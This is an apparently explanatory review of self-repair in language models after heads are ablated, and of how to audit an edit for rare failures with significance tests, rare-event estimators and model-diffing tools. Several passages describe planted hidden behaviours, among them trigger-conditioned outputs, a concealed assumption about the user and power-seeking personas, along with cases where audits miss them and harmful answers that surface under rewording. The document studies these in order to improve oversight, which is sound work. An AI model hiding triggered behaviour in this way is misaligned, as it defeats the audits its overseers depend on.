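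Whole layers are large targets, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads in several model families and measured the results on ordinary training text. They defined

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution to it

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

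Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens to which each contributed most, meaning that other components compensated when the head was ablated. The compensation was usually incomplete, so ablation still made predictions slightly but noticeably worse on average. It also varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Other components might make up for almost nothing on one token and for more than the head's entire contribution on another, in which case the model predicted better without the head.

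Some of this repair is only arithmetic. Before calculating the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Deleting a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the same division leaves everything else slightly larger. If S is the size before the deletion and S′ the size after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's contribution

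With an original logit of 10, a head that contributed 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.02 · 10 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.31. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, a figure they describe as a rough indication. Apart from a fixed bias in some models, rescaling multiplies every logit by the same number, so it can make the model more confident again but can't restore a right answer that has fallen behind a wrong one.

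The type of ablation affects how much rescaling occurs. For one head in a small Pythia model, the stream shrank on 91% of the tokens examined under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Permanently deleting a head is equivalent to zero ablation, so the results of a company that does this may include more rescaling than most laboratory results do.

A few neurons accounted for much of the remaining repair, usually by lowering the correct token's logit less than they did before the removal. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in more than 40% of cases. Different neurons helped on different prompts. In a small model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

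### How to find a backup that does nothing yet

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the name sentences in GPT-2 small. On their prompts, the intact model has a margin of 2.57 logits, so the right name is about 13 times as likely as the wrong one. Deleting the three name movers lowers the margin by only 0.28, to 2.29, which still makes the right name about 10 times as likely. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. Deleting the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

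To confirm that the backups caused the repair, Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

They then looked for a way to find such backups without knowing them in advance. Their method starts from a set of components that someone plans to remove and gives every other component a score:

score = size of its ablation effect with the set removed − size of its ablation effect with the set present

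The ablation effect is the change in the logits when a component is deleted. Its size is the variance of these changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. A deletion that raises every logit by 3 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and its effect correctly has size zero. A head's score is the size of its effect once the name movers are gone minus the size in the intact model, so a head whose effect grows from 0.01 to 0.40 scores 0.39. An important head still scores zero if its effect is the same size in both cases.

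In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score computed only from the intact model did so 67% of the time, and measuring effects only after the removal, without the subtraction, did so about 76% of the time. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, which did about as much damage as removing the name movers. The score then ranked a backup above another head only 40% of the time, so it depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage the removal does.

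They also proved that tests on the intact model can miss a backup completely. In their proof, the answer depends on the quantity

[q + (1 − q) · b] · w

Here w is the signal that produces the answer, q is 1 while the main components are present and 0 once they are gone, and b is 1 if the backup is present and 0 if not. When q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so deleting the backup changes nothing and the slope of the output with respect to b is zero. The same would be true of a component with no connection to the answer. When q is 0, the bracket equals b, and the entire answer depends on the backup.

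A score based only on a component's activity, its slope or the effect of ablating it alone in the intact model cannot distinguish these two components. The weight-times-slope score that Orgad and colleagues used is one such score. It would be zero for the weights of a perfectly dormant backup, so even a preservation set full of sentences about Mary and John would not protect them.

Real backups are rarely so well hidden. Those in GPT-2 already contributed 0.57 logits, which probably explains why scores from the intact model did better than chance. The new score also worked less well outside this example. It agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. However, scoring the 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-weight Llama model took only six minutes on one graphics processor, so a company could run it on its list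 of toxic heads before deleting them.

### The counterweight account

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components already counteract a signal in the intact model and stop doing so when the signal disappears. The word "backup" suggests that idle components start working, but in their account none do.

Suppose head P adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron N, which responds to P's output, subtracts 0.7. Deleting P removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The fall is smaller only because N has stopped subtracting, even though N appears to have supplied the missing 0.7.

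A single deletion can't show whether N switched on or responded in proportion to the signal, so Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal in steps. They asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether simple statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in only one fact. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They set the core's activation to

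m − (λ / 2) · Δ

where m is the average of its activations on the two statements and Δ is the activation on the partner minus the activation on the statement being tested. The "dose" λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the core doesn't distinguish between the two statements, and −1 when it has the value that belongs to the partner. At each dose, they measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the right verdict and fitted a straight line:

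contribution = own + γ · λ

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay. For example, a made-up component with own = 0.2 and γ = −1 contributes −0.8 in the normal model, 0.2 at a dose of 0, and 1.2 at a dose of −1. Someone who compared only the first two values might conclude that the component had switched on, because its contribution changed from harmful to helpful.

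Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 "directions" (single neurons or similarly small parts of heads and MLP layers) that the core could influence. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. Slopes also tended to be steeper where the weights showed that what the core writes more closely matched what the direction reads (rank correlation 0.73). In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could influence followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

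The evidence for a general law is limited. It comes mainly from one task, with the verdict read at a single position in the text. The 81 directions were selected because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the large share of counterweights may not be typical of the network. The response is smooth across the intermediate doses, but these results can't rule out a slight curve.

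The law also covers only doses between −1 and 1, and the response levels off beyond −1. Ordinary deletion, which sets the activation to zero, can fall well outside this range. If the core's activation is 5 on a statement and 3 on its partner, then m = 4 and Δ = −2, and deletion is a dose of −4. Deleting such a neuron removes the signal and also pushes the activation far past 3, its value for the opposite answer.

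### Do the two accounts conflict?

The backup and counterweight descriptions conflict less than their language suggests. A backup that worked like a switch would contribute the same amount until the signal fell below some level, then suddenly contribute more, while a counterweight would respond in proportion to even a small reduction. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew as they deleted more of the three name movers. This fits a proportional response better than a single switch, although three steps are too few to settle the question.

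The formula in their proof can also describe a counterweight. The proof only needs q to be 0 or 1, but if q could take values in between, the backup's contribution would be (1 − q) · w. This is linear in q, with own = w and γ = −w, and equals zero in the intact model. A component can therefore follow the linear law of Ahmad and colleagues exactly and still go undetected by tests that delete it alone.

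The accounts differ more over what the components were doing before the removal. The eight backups in GPT-2 together already favored the right name by 0.57 logits. Under the linear law, a component can have a negative slope and still make a positive contribution, but it then compensates by helping more, not by ceasing to oppose the answer.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of response in one experiment, again with sentences about two names. They deleted retrieval heads, which copy the right name from earlier in the sentence, and divided up the result as follows:

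margin lost = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − rescaling

"Suppression released" comes from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 XL, deleting ten retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Copy-suppression heads accounted for 0.32 of this because they subtracted less, all the other heads and MLP layers added a net 0.51, and the remaining 0.14 was mostly rescaling. The repair therefore involved both weaker suppression and added contributions from other components, although the 0.51 may include the effect of some suppressing components that Gupta and colleagues did not identify as copy-suppression heads.

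In a smaller model, they also removed the retrieval heads' output from the inputs of the backup heads alone, leaving it available everywhere else. The backup heads barely responded, although they did respond when the retrieval heads were removed entirely. This suggests that the change reached the backup heads mainly through other components, so a direct connection between the retrieval heads and the backup heads can't fully explain the compensation.

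If the counterweight account holds generally, an engineer could estimate the compensation before deleting anything by examining the weights or slightly reducing a head's output. But if some backups respond only to a large loss, the engineer has to delete the first set of components and test the rest of the model again.

### Larger models compensated less

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. When they removed heads that contributed 0.5 logits to the margin, the model with 410 million weights more than made up for the loss, ending with a slightly higher margin than before. The model with 12 billion weights lost about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits.

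A second test removed roughly 0.8 logits from each model and then prevented some of the remaining heads from responding. A negative number means the margin improved.

| Model size | Contribution removed | Margin lost | Margin lost with backups held fixed | Margin lost with backups and copy-suppression heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
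| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Holding the backups fixed made every model worse, so large models have backups. With both groups held fixed, the three largest models lost more than the deleted heads had directly contributed. In those models, the two groups' responses were also making up for harm that the deletion caused later in the network.

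One reason for the difference is that the small model had more suppression to release. Its copy-suppression heads normally lowered the margin by about 25% of its final value, compared with 5% in the largest model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot the answer and then correct it, but they have not proved this.

This is partly good news for the company with the toxic heads, because a large model may hide less of the damage. But a removal that looks safe in a small test model may also do more harm in the full-sized one. A test that only counts right answers could miss the damage at any size, because these models started with average margins of around 4, and a loss of 0.58 rarely changes which name the model ranks first. All of this evidence comes from one simple task.

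### Redundant heads and retrained models

An ability can also survive a removal because many components were already doing the same work. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) found evidence of this for induction heads, which copy from earlier in the text. Using only the weights of GPT-2 small, Wang compared what each component writes to the residual stream with what the others read from it, and grouped strongly connected heads together. One group of 30 heads contained all five heads that standard tests identify as induction heads.

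To measure copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. The model can't predict random tokens the first time, so any improvement in its predictions the second time has to come from copying. Holding the five induction heads at their average output removed 60.8% of this improvement. Holding all 30 heads at their average output removed 94.7%, while doing the same to random sets of 30 heads from the same layers typically removed 1.9%. The other 25 heads do very little individually but can together support about a third of the ability.

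Deleting only the heads with the highest scores left more than a third of the behavior in place, but this may not be self-repair. Wang did not measure whether the 25 heads contributed more once the five were gone. Rushing and Nanda had the impression, from informal observation, that other components don't repair the loss of induction heads.

Training can also teach the remaining components to replace what was removed. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) fine-tuned four chat models to behave safely while gradually pruning the neurons most important to that behavior, then restored those neurons. The pruning led other parts of each model to learn to support the behavior. This is retraining rather than self-repair, but like the recovery of Orgad and colleagues' pruned models after fine-tuning, it shows that a behavior need not depend on the components that first produced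 it.

### Consequences for a targeted removal

The experiments on self-repair tested models on names, facts, copying and true-or-false verdicts. None involved deleting an unwanted behavior from an assistant, so applying their results to the company with the toxic attention heads is mostly inference.

A removal could look harmless because other components compensate for it. Suppose some of the toxic heads also help the model quote abusive messages, and other heads take over when they are gone. Where this self-repair works, the model still quotes correctly, which protects users. But the ability now depends on the backup heads, and a score taken after the removal doesn't show this.

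A second removal could then do more damage than the first. The 1.9-fold effect in GPT-2 shows that this can happen with name sentences. If the company later deletes other heads to stop a different behavior, including the backups for quotation, the ability to quote could disappear all at once. The second edit would seem entirely responsible, although it might have been harmless in the original model. The first edit might instead delete dormant backups with no measurable effect, and the second might delete the heads they would have replaced. Quantizing the model after a removal might cause similar trouble if it damages the backups, but no study here tested that combination.

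The target behavior could also survive the removal. Deleting GPT-2's three name movers would not have stopped it from naming the right person. The same kind of repair may explain why, in a model with 70 billion weights, zeroing the heads most associated with toxic words worked no better than zeroing random heads, though nobody has checked. Because repair varies so much between tokens, insults might stop on the prompts the company tested but continue on others.

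Rare inputs are the greatest concern, because repair measured on common text may not carry over to them. Rushing and Nanda did not compare common inputs with rare ones, but they found that repair depends on different neurons for different prompts, and an unusual prompt may have none that help. Suppose that when a moderator asks for an exact quotation, the right word leads a milder one by 1 logit, and a deleted head used to supply 1.5 logits in favor of the right word. If other components make up for 70% of the loss, the lead shrinks to 0.55 and the quotation stays exact. If they make up for only 20%, the milder word moves ahead by 0.2 and the model softens the message. If this happened at one token in 10,000 and repair was 70% everywhere else, average repair would still be 69.995%.

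## How can a rare behavior be tested after a removal?

Self-repair can fail on a rare input without changing an average score, so an auditor who suspects a loss has to test that behavior separately. For example, the company with the toxic heads might want to know whether its assistant still quotes abusive messages exactly. Ordinary use is a poor source of test cases. If 1 request in 10,000 asks for such a quotation, finding 300 of them takes about

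300 × 10,000 = 3,000,000 requests

and someone has to pick the 300 out of the three million. It would be easier to write the requests or collect them from moderators. The size of a dedicated test set like this doesn't depend on how rare the behavior is. The set can't show how often the behavior comes up, so the company still needs usage logs for that.

### What does a clean result prove?

Suppose the edited model passes all 300 tests. If its true failure rate on such requests is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

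(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a model passes all 300 tests of a behavior, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no failures. A single failure in n tests raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 tests.

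If a model fails on 1% of a kind of request that makes up 1 in 10,000 requests, it fails this way once per million requests. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. An assistant with that much use would fail this way about 2,500 times a day.

The formula assumes the tests are independent. If the 300 requests are 30 different abusive messages in ten wordings each, and the model treats all wordings of a message alike, only 30 of the tests are independent and the bound is about 10%.

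The bound also describes an average over requests, not the safety of each one. Assistants usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five chat models on 313 harmful requests. When a Llama model with 8 billion weights always chose the most likely token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When the model instead chose tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

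Some of that increase may come from the automatic grader. A grader that flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests, even if every answer were harmless.

### A full audit of the toxic heads

Li and colleagues tested their 12 cuts in GPT-2 on only three kinds of text and did not compare them with 12 random cuts. An audit for rare behaviors needs more groups of test items, and it needs that random comparison. If the company deleted 32 heads, it could use eight groups:

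| | Involves abusive language | Doesn't involve abusive language |
|---|---|---|
| Common request | Summarize an angry customer's complaint | Summarize a meeting |
| Rare input | Translate a threatening letter from Faroese | Translate a recipe from Faroese |
| Rare answer | Explain the origin of an obscure regional slur | Name the engineer of a little-known bridge |
| Rare situation | Quote an abusive message exactly for a moderator | Decline an unusual dangerous request |

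The left column covers behaviors that probably share components with the target. The right column covers unrelated tasks, because side effects can reach those too. For example, removing refusal changed stock predictions. Within each group, forecasts from random damage can suggest which items are fragile. A needless refusal counts as a failure in every group except the last.

The original and edited models answer the same items, with the same software and scoring rules. The original model answers them twice, to measure how many results change without any edit. The company then counts broken and healed items in each group and reports the worst group's result as well as the average.

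The number of items depends on how small a loss the company wants to detect. Suppose a loss of 5 points would matter, and that it would consist of 7% of items breaking and 2% healing. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, a group needs about 220 items for an 80% chance of detecting this loss. But if nothing had changed, eight such tests would still have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups, so each group has to meet a threshold of 0.625%. The requirement becomes

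n = ((2.498 · √0.09 + 0.842 · √(0.09 − 0.05²)) / 0.05)² ≈ 400 items

where 0.09 is the churn and 0.05 is the loss.

To claim that no group lost as much as 5 points, the company also has to run the half of the paired equivalence test that rules out losses on each group. It doesn't have to correct for multiple comparisons, because every group must pass. But if each group has an 80% chance of passing, all eight will pass only 17% of the time. For an 80% chance that all eight pass, the company needs about 460 items per group, assuming 9% churn and no real change. With 500 items per group, or 4,000 in total, it could do both analyses.

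### Random heads and several strengths

The company should also make 19 control models, each with 32 random heads deleted from the same layers as the toxic heads. For each of the 20 models, including the one without the toxic heads, it then finds the loss in the worst group. If the toxic heads were no different from random heads, the real removal would have a 1-in-20 chance of causing the largest loss. Comparing worst groups also accounts for the number of groups, since each random removal has just as many groups in which it could do badly.

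Even a harmless removal will usually appear to hurt the worst of eight groups by chance. With 500 items per group and 9% churn, the apparent loss in that group would average about 2 points.

The controls show whether the choice of heads caused the damage, but they can't show that a removal is safe. Orgad and colleagues' random deletions did no measurable harm, while deleting the weights they had chosen caused severe over-refusal. Even if random removals did as much damage as the real one, the real one would still have made the model worse for users.

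The last part of the audit varies the strength of the removal by deleting the 8, 16, 32 and 64 highest-ranked heads. If deleting 16 heads is enough to stop the insults, the company can keep the other 16. Deleting 64 may reveal a loss that self-repair hides at 32, although removing the heads together with their backups would test this more directly. If the company uses these results to pick a strength, it needs new items for the final test, because the chosen strength may have scored well on the old ones partly by luck.

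The test takes 25 runs, with two for the original model, one for each of the four strengths, and 19 for the controls. At 4,000 items per run, that is 100,000 answers, whereas finding 300 quotations in ordinary use would take three million requests.

The results for 32 heads might look like this made-up example:

| Group | Items | Broke | Healed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotations of abusive messages | 500 | 45 | 5 | −8.0 points |
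| Threatening letters in Faroese | 500 | 15 | 5 | −2.0 points |
| The other six groups together | 3,000 | 90 | 90 | 0.0 points |
| All items | 4,000 | 150 | 100 | −1.25 points |

The average loss is small, but the loss in quotations is far too large to be chance. If no group lost more than 3 points in any control, the choice of heads is the likely cause. The Faroese result is uncertain. If the removal were equally likely to break an item or fix it, at least 15 of 20 changes would be losses 2.1% of the time. That is below 5% but above the corrected threshold of 0.625%, so the company should test more letters before drawing a conclusion.

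### Failures too rare for a test set

Some failures are unacceptable even at a rate of one in a million. By the 3/n rule, ruling out that rate takes three million answers without a failure, so several teams have looked for ways to estimate tiny probabilities from far fewer samples.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simple form of this problem. A model reads a random string of tokens from a source such as English words or Python code, and outputs its most likely next token. The task is to estimate how often that token is a particular target. Wu and Hilton used eight sources, three small transformers with one, two or four layers, and targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To establish the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion strings from each source through each model. Each estimation method was limited to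 about 65,000 model runs.

Their best methods used importance sampling, which draws strings from an altered source that makes the rare event common and then corrects for the alteration. Each string that produces the event counts as

probability under the true source / probability under the altered source

and every other string counts as zero. The estimate is the average over all strings. Suppose the event occurs once in a million strings from the true source and once in ten from the altered one, and the ratio is 10⁻⁵ each time. Among 1,000 strings, about 100 produce the event, so the estimate is 100 · 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶. The risk is that the altered source may miss some of the ways in which the event can happen. The estimate is then usually too low, and it is zero if no string produces the event.

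Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), works without finding such a string. It splits the model's final activation for each string into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 activations yield 4.3 billion combinations. The estimated probability is the share of combinations that would produce the target. The method works well only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

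In the four-layer model, the typical (root-mean-square) error was a factor of about 5 for the better importance-sampling method and 9 for QLD, compared with 14 for guessing the same probability every time. These figures understate the error an auditor would face, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't know. They made this adjustment partly because their measure of error is infinite when an estimate is zero.

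### Scoring an estimate of zero

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a way to score the raw estimates. With a true probability t and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton had used

t/e − ln(t/e) − 1

By this measure, an estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. The replacement is

∫ (s − t) · (s + ε)^(−α) ds, from s = t to s = e

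The small constant ε keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite. The exponent α sets the relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates, which are about equal at α = 1.5. Above that, underestimates are penalized more. The score is "proper", meaning that an estimator gets the best expected score by reporting its actual best estimate.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimator that replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. It starts with 2,000 activations and measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit for each. It keeps the closest 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, moves the copies slightly at random and repeats until the target's logit is the highest. If that takes 18 rounds, the estimate is about 0.4¹⁸, or 7 in 100 million.

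Which method had the lower loss depended on α. In the four-layer model with α at 1.5, the new method had an average loss of 27.6, compared with 47.0 for QLD. With α at 2, QLD had the lower loss, 857 compared with 4,547, because it tends to overestimate. An auditor who mainly fears false reassurance might therefore prefer QLD, even though its estimates are more biased.

Neither method is reliable for a single target. The new method's errors had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude across targets, depending on the model and source, so an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. The rarest true values are also uncertain, since a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to only about four occurrences in 4.3 billion strings. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification. All of this work concerns single tokens and random strings in models with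 at most four layers, so these methods can't yet estimate how often an assistant would soften a quotation.

### Rare answers to a known request

Other methods estimate the probability of a full answer to one fixed request. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, but altered the model instead of the source. They added a direction to the residual stream that made harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the answers. Their models had 1 to 8 billion weights, except for Phi-4, which was somewhat larger. They could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling. Much smaller estimates are harder to trust because the 10,000 direct samples they used as a check would seldom contain even one case.

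The company could adapt this to check for insults that survive the removal. The original model insults people more often, so the company could sample answers from it and weight each one by the ratio of its probability under the edited model to its probability under the original. Someone would have to validate this first, because the ratios can vary enormously for long answers.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them. They tested more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, in GPT-2 small and a Gemma model with 2.6 billion weights. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ that depended on particular tokens appearing in GPT-2's output, they used 128 samples per estimate after training, and on average 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor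 of about 16 of the true value. They chose events whose probabilities they could verify, and these are simpler than a subtly softened quotation.

Liu and colleagues estimate a rare event's probability without altering the model. They pause the answers partway, group them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event, and give the likelier groups more continuations. If two unfinished answers with a total weight of 0.01 become ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.001. The total weight doesn't change, so the estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes it less precise.

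Accurate estimates for the requests in a test set don't cover the worst request users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to the ten riskiest test requests and extended it to larger numbers of requests. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 requests from 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, and they did not test what happens when users change their behavior.

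### Errors from prompts, graders and the list itself

Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. This example is extreme because 19% is the highest of 25 estimates, but it shows why the company's 500 quotation requests should vary in both their messages and their wording.

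Graders also make errors. A program can check an exact quotation by comparing it with the source, but judging an explanation of a slur takes a person or another model. If the grader misses half of all failures, 300 apparent passes rule out only failure rates above 2%, instead of 1%. If it wrongly fails 2% of good answers, it will report about six failures in 300 answers from a perfect model.

Using the same grader for both models cancels these errors only if they are equally common in both. They may not be, because a softened quotation reads well and could fool a grader more easily than the original model's mistakes do. People should therefore check a sample of answers from each model without knowing which model produced each answer.

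Even with perfect prompts and grading, the audit would cover only its eight groups. If the deleted heads also helped the assistant track who said what in a long conversation, the assistant could pass all 4,000 items and still mix up the speakers.

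## How can an audit find side effects nobody thought to test?

To catch a loss like mixed-up speakers, the company could ask more broadly how the original and edited assistants differ. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that human-written benchmarks test only for risks that someone has already thought of. Several teams have therefore built tools that compare two versions of a model without a list of behaviors to check. This is called model diffing, after the "diff" programs that show developers what changed between two versions of a file.

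### Proposing a difference and testing it blind

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare the answers of two models in five steps:

1. They sort a large set of prompts into groups by topic.
2. Both models answer the same prompts in their own words.
3. For each group, a language model reads 20 answers from each model and describes a difference between them.
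4. A second language model gets this description and a series of new answers from the same group. Without knowing which model wrote each answer, it rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
5. A statistical test keeps the descriptions whose ratings separate the two models.

The AUC measures separation as the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the original model gets a higher rating than one from the modified model. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

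With 135 groups, some useless descriptions would pass an ordinary test by luck. Pope and colleagues limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted descriptions that are false, to 5%. They rank the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.05 · i / 135

where i is its place in the ranking. They accept that description and every one ranked above it. If only one passes, its p-value has to be below 0.00037, but if 40 pass, the fortieth only has to be below 0.015. This is more lenient than the Bonferroni correction, which suits a search, because a later test of the specific behavior can weed out false leads.

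### What the planted differences show

Pope and colleagues checked the method on differences they had planted, comparing a Gemini model with a copy instructed to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Buddhist or someone who wants power. They ran each of 36 personas four times and looked for it only in the 35 groups of prompts about the other personas. In every run, at least one group produced a description that matched the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did. The rate ranged from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed, to 88% for a desire to influence the world.

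But the copy received its instruction with every prompt, so almost any answer could show the difference. The 65% therefore doesn't measure sensitivity to a change that appears in very few answers.

The audit is likely to miss a rare change as early as step 3. If a removal alters 1% of the answers in a group, the 20 answers from the edited model have only an 18% chance of including an altered one. If it alters 1 in 10,000, the chance is 0.2%.

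Suppose the describing model guesses the right difference anyway. If a share f of the answers changed, and the rating model recognizes all of those but rates the rest at random, then

AUC = 0.5 + f / 2

Pope and colleagues give a formula for the number of ratings needed:

N ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (3 · (AUC − 0.5)²)

Detecting a change in 1% of answers takes about 237,000 ratings, using z₁ = 3.374 for the strictest threshold and z₂ = 0.842 for an 80% chance of success. Pope and colleagues used between 80 and 400 per description. With 400, a change would have to affect about 24% of the answers in the group to be detected as reliably. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes random ratings. If every unchanged answer got the same rating, about a dozen altered answers would be enough, but including that many would still take around 2,400 ratings.

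These shares apply within a group, so a side effect that is rare in ordinary use can be easy to find if the prompts include a group where it is common. With a group of quotation requests, the method might quickly find that the company's assistant softens insults. But somebody would have to include those requests, and Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare failures.

### Three modified models

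Pope and colleagues also compared three real modified models with their originals. The table shows how many descriptions passed the test, averaged over three runs.

| Modification | Statements about personality and values (135 groups) | Openings of Wikipedia sentences (50 groups) | Questions about misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
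| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The first and third modifications fine-tuned the model, and the second wrote new facts into its weights. None of them deleted heads or neurons, so the results are only indirect evidence about the company's component removal.

Editing ten facts had side effects that no one would have thought to test. When asked to complete sentences about entertainers, the edited model often described them as political figures with ties to the Soviet Union or Albania. This is probably because one of the edits had inserted Tirana, Albania's capital, as the answer to a question. A conventional test measured how likely each model was to say it agreed with a statement, and the result barely changed (by about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1).

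After unlearning Harry Potter, the model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong when completing Wikipedia sentences about unrelated people and institutions. None of the descriptions of these changes mentioned Harry Potter. But the effect was small, with an AUC of at most 0.644, and detecting it depended on the rating model. Across all three sets of prompts, about ten descriptions passed with the usual rating model, but only one or two passed with each of two alternatives.

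### Reading every pair of answers, or writing new prompts

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of comparing two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model described the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped similar descriptions. In the other, a separate model read all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder identified features that were active more often on one model's answers. The two methods did about equally well at finding differences that held up on new prompts. The language model gave broader descriptions, such as more use of tables, while the autoencoder picked out details, such as the characters that draw a table.

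An uncommon difference is easier to find by reading every pair than by reading 20 answers. Both methods found that one model, fine-tuned on risky financial advice, sometimes gave harmful advice. The language model's description of this behavior applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model every time.

Both methods missed the planted behavior in another model, which had been trained to assume that the user is a woman. Few of the 1,000 prompts could have revealed this assumption, and the model never stated it in its answers. Kempf and colleagues recognized this miss only because they already knew what the model had been trained to do. For an ordinary modified model, whose changes aren't known in advance, their evaluation can't show how many real differences the methods missed.

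An auditor that writes its own prompts can go beyond a fixed set of tests. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, a language model prompted the two models being compared for up to ten rounds, with a different starting prompt for each of 50 runs. In one comparison of two Gemini models, the auditor found that one model added suicide helplines when refusing requests about weapons, even when nobody had mentioned self-harm.

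The same team also ran the closest available test of rare triggers. They made a model answer in French, avoid the letter "e" or use British spelling, but only when a prompt had a certain property. Some of these properties appeared in all 50 starting prompts, but only four prompts mentioned an animal and none contained spelling errors. The agents were generally better at finding what had changed than at finding which prompts triggered the change. In one run where spelling errors were the trigger, the agent reported only an irrelevant difference in how the models described themselves.

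Even this test provides little evidence about behaviors that are rare in real use, because people often misspell words and mention animals. The agents also failed to find the assumption that the user is a woman.

### Comparing internal features

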